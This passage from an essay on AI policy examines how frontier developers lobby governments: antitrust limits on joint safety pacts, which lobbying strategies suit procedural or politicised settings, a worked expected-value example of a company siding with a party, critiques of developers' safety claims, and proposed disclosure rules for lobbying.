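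OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Whether the arrangement is legal could also depend on its form. In the version that Kaplan attributes to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, each developer would adopt the common limits individually. That looks less like an illegal agreement than a pact between rivals would, though the difference would be smaller if each company promised to comply only if the others did.

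A limit set by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers could lobby for it together and then each obey it. It could also come with inspections and penalties. But Congress would have to pass the law, so developers that want limits soon have reason to adopt their own while they campaign for it.

### How the setting changes the best strategy

Where regulation is mainly procedural, officials need evidence that will hold up under public comment and court review. Developers gain from providing reliable technical information and keeping their positions consistent, because the same officials and legislators will remember how they behaved when the next bill comes up. Where regulation is more politicised, a meeting with the right person may achieve more than a detailed submission. But a company that relies on one party's favour can lose it at the next election, as companies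 with ties to the Democrats did after the party lost Congress in 1994.

The table gives a result that would count against each strategy.

| Strategy | Where it should work best | Evidence that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing research and testifying | Procedural settings | Randomly chosen offices that receive a briefing act no differently from the others |
| Backing a bill | Procedural settings | The changes a company requests appear no more often in later drafts than those it opposes |
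| One federal standard | Procedural settings, if the states also gain | Similar bills attract more sponsors when they leave out preemption |
| Funding elections | Little-noticed races in either setting | Legislators the group threatened sponsor as many AI bills as similar legislators it ignored |
| Courting the executive | Politicised settings | Officials treat companies with and without access alike |
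| Going to court | Countries with independent courts | Officials reimpose the same measure under another law |
| Voluntary commitments | Either setting, with outside checks | Evaluators find broken promises and the company changes nothing |
| Acting with rivals | Settings where a public body supervises the work | Members exceed the agreed limits without consequences |

An invented example shows when it might pay a developer to side with one party. Suppose alignment is worth 10 to the developer if that party governs and minus 8 if it does not, while neutrality is worth 3 either way. If p is the probability that the party governs, alignment is worth

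10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

on average. This is more than 3 only when p is above 11/18, or about 61%. At 50%, alignment is worth just 1. At 70%, it is worth 4.6.

The example assumes that the governing party leaves neutral companies alone. If it punishes them, so that neutrality is worth 0 when the party governs and 3 when it does not, aligning with the party is the better choice once p is above 11/21, or about 52%. Retaliation can push companies to take sides even when either side is about equally likely to win the election.

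The choice also depends on how far ahead a company looks. Suppose the figures are yearly, and the favoured party is certain to govern for two more years and has an even chance of governing in each later year. Alignment then brings 20 over the first two years and an average of 1 a year afterwards, compared with 3 every year for neutrality. Neutrality's total overtakes alignment's only after seven further years. An executive who expects to leave sooner, or a company that needs a contract immediately, may therefore choose alignment even if it hurts the company in the long run.

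The example leaves out other complications. One party can hold the presidency while the other controls Congress, as will happen in Washington from January 2027. A company can agree with a party on one issue and oppose it on another. A neutral company may lose contracts to an aligned rival. The figures cover only the company's gains, so a strategy that benefits the developer may still be bad for the public.

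### Whether developers' safety claims help the public

Critics argue that developers invoke safety to escape oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. The subscribers' lead lawyer warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". An exemption could let the largest developers divide up a market while claiming to protect people.

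In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive warned about the speed of AI development. Investors will expect growth, so even an executive with sincere worries will face pressure to keep going.

Developers have used security arguments against safety laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued in 2024 that California's SB 1047 could increase national security risks by driving advanced research abroad. The risk may have been real, but a legislator would have had trouble checking it without seeing the company's plans.

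Defenders of this engagement reply that governments cannot write good rules without developers' knowledge. The best recent example is Kaplan's disclosure about training compute, which showed legislators a gap in California's law, and Anthropic benefits from that gap. Anthropic's published loss figures and METR's access also gave outsiders information that they had not obtained through any law.

Both sides can be right, because a company can supply accurate facts while omitting those that would hurt it. Legislators will learn more by asking whether a proposal would restrict the company proposing it, whether outsiders could detect a violation, and whether anyone could impose a penalty than by arguing about whether executives are sincere. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law does better on these questions than a private agreement to slow down.

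### Rules that would keep engagement honest

US lobbying reports list a company's spending, the subjects it lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted. They do not have to name individual officials or describe what the company asked for. The European Commission goes further in one respect by requiring its commissioners to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Legislators could add several rules for large AI developers:

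- **Draft laws:** A company that gives legislators bill text would have to publish it within a few weeks. The public saw Anthropic's draft bill in October only because Politico published it.
- **Trade associations:** A company would list the groups it funds and the positions they take on AI bills. Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three groups, so its own public statements would not have revealed its full role.
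- **Outside evaluations:** A regulator would receive the full report in confidence, and the public version would explain what the company had withheld and why.
- **Joint safety talks:** A government observer would attend, the companies would publish minutes, and they could not discuss prices or customers.
- **Early access:** Officials who show a developer a draft rule would have to offer it to independent researchers and affected groups at the same time, with funding for those that could not otherwise take part.

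These rules would also have drawbacks. Publishing the details of a security flaw could help attackers, and a company may speak less frankly if rivals will read what it says. Delayed publication and confidential reports to a regulator would reduce both problems. Legislators could exempt small organisations to spare them the paperwork, provided that a large developer could not use an exempt organisation to hide its lobbying.
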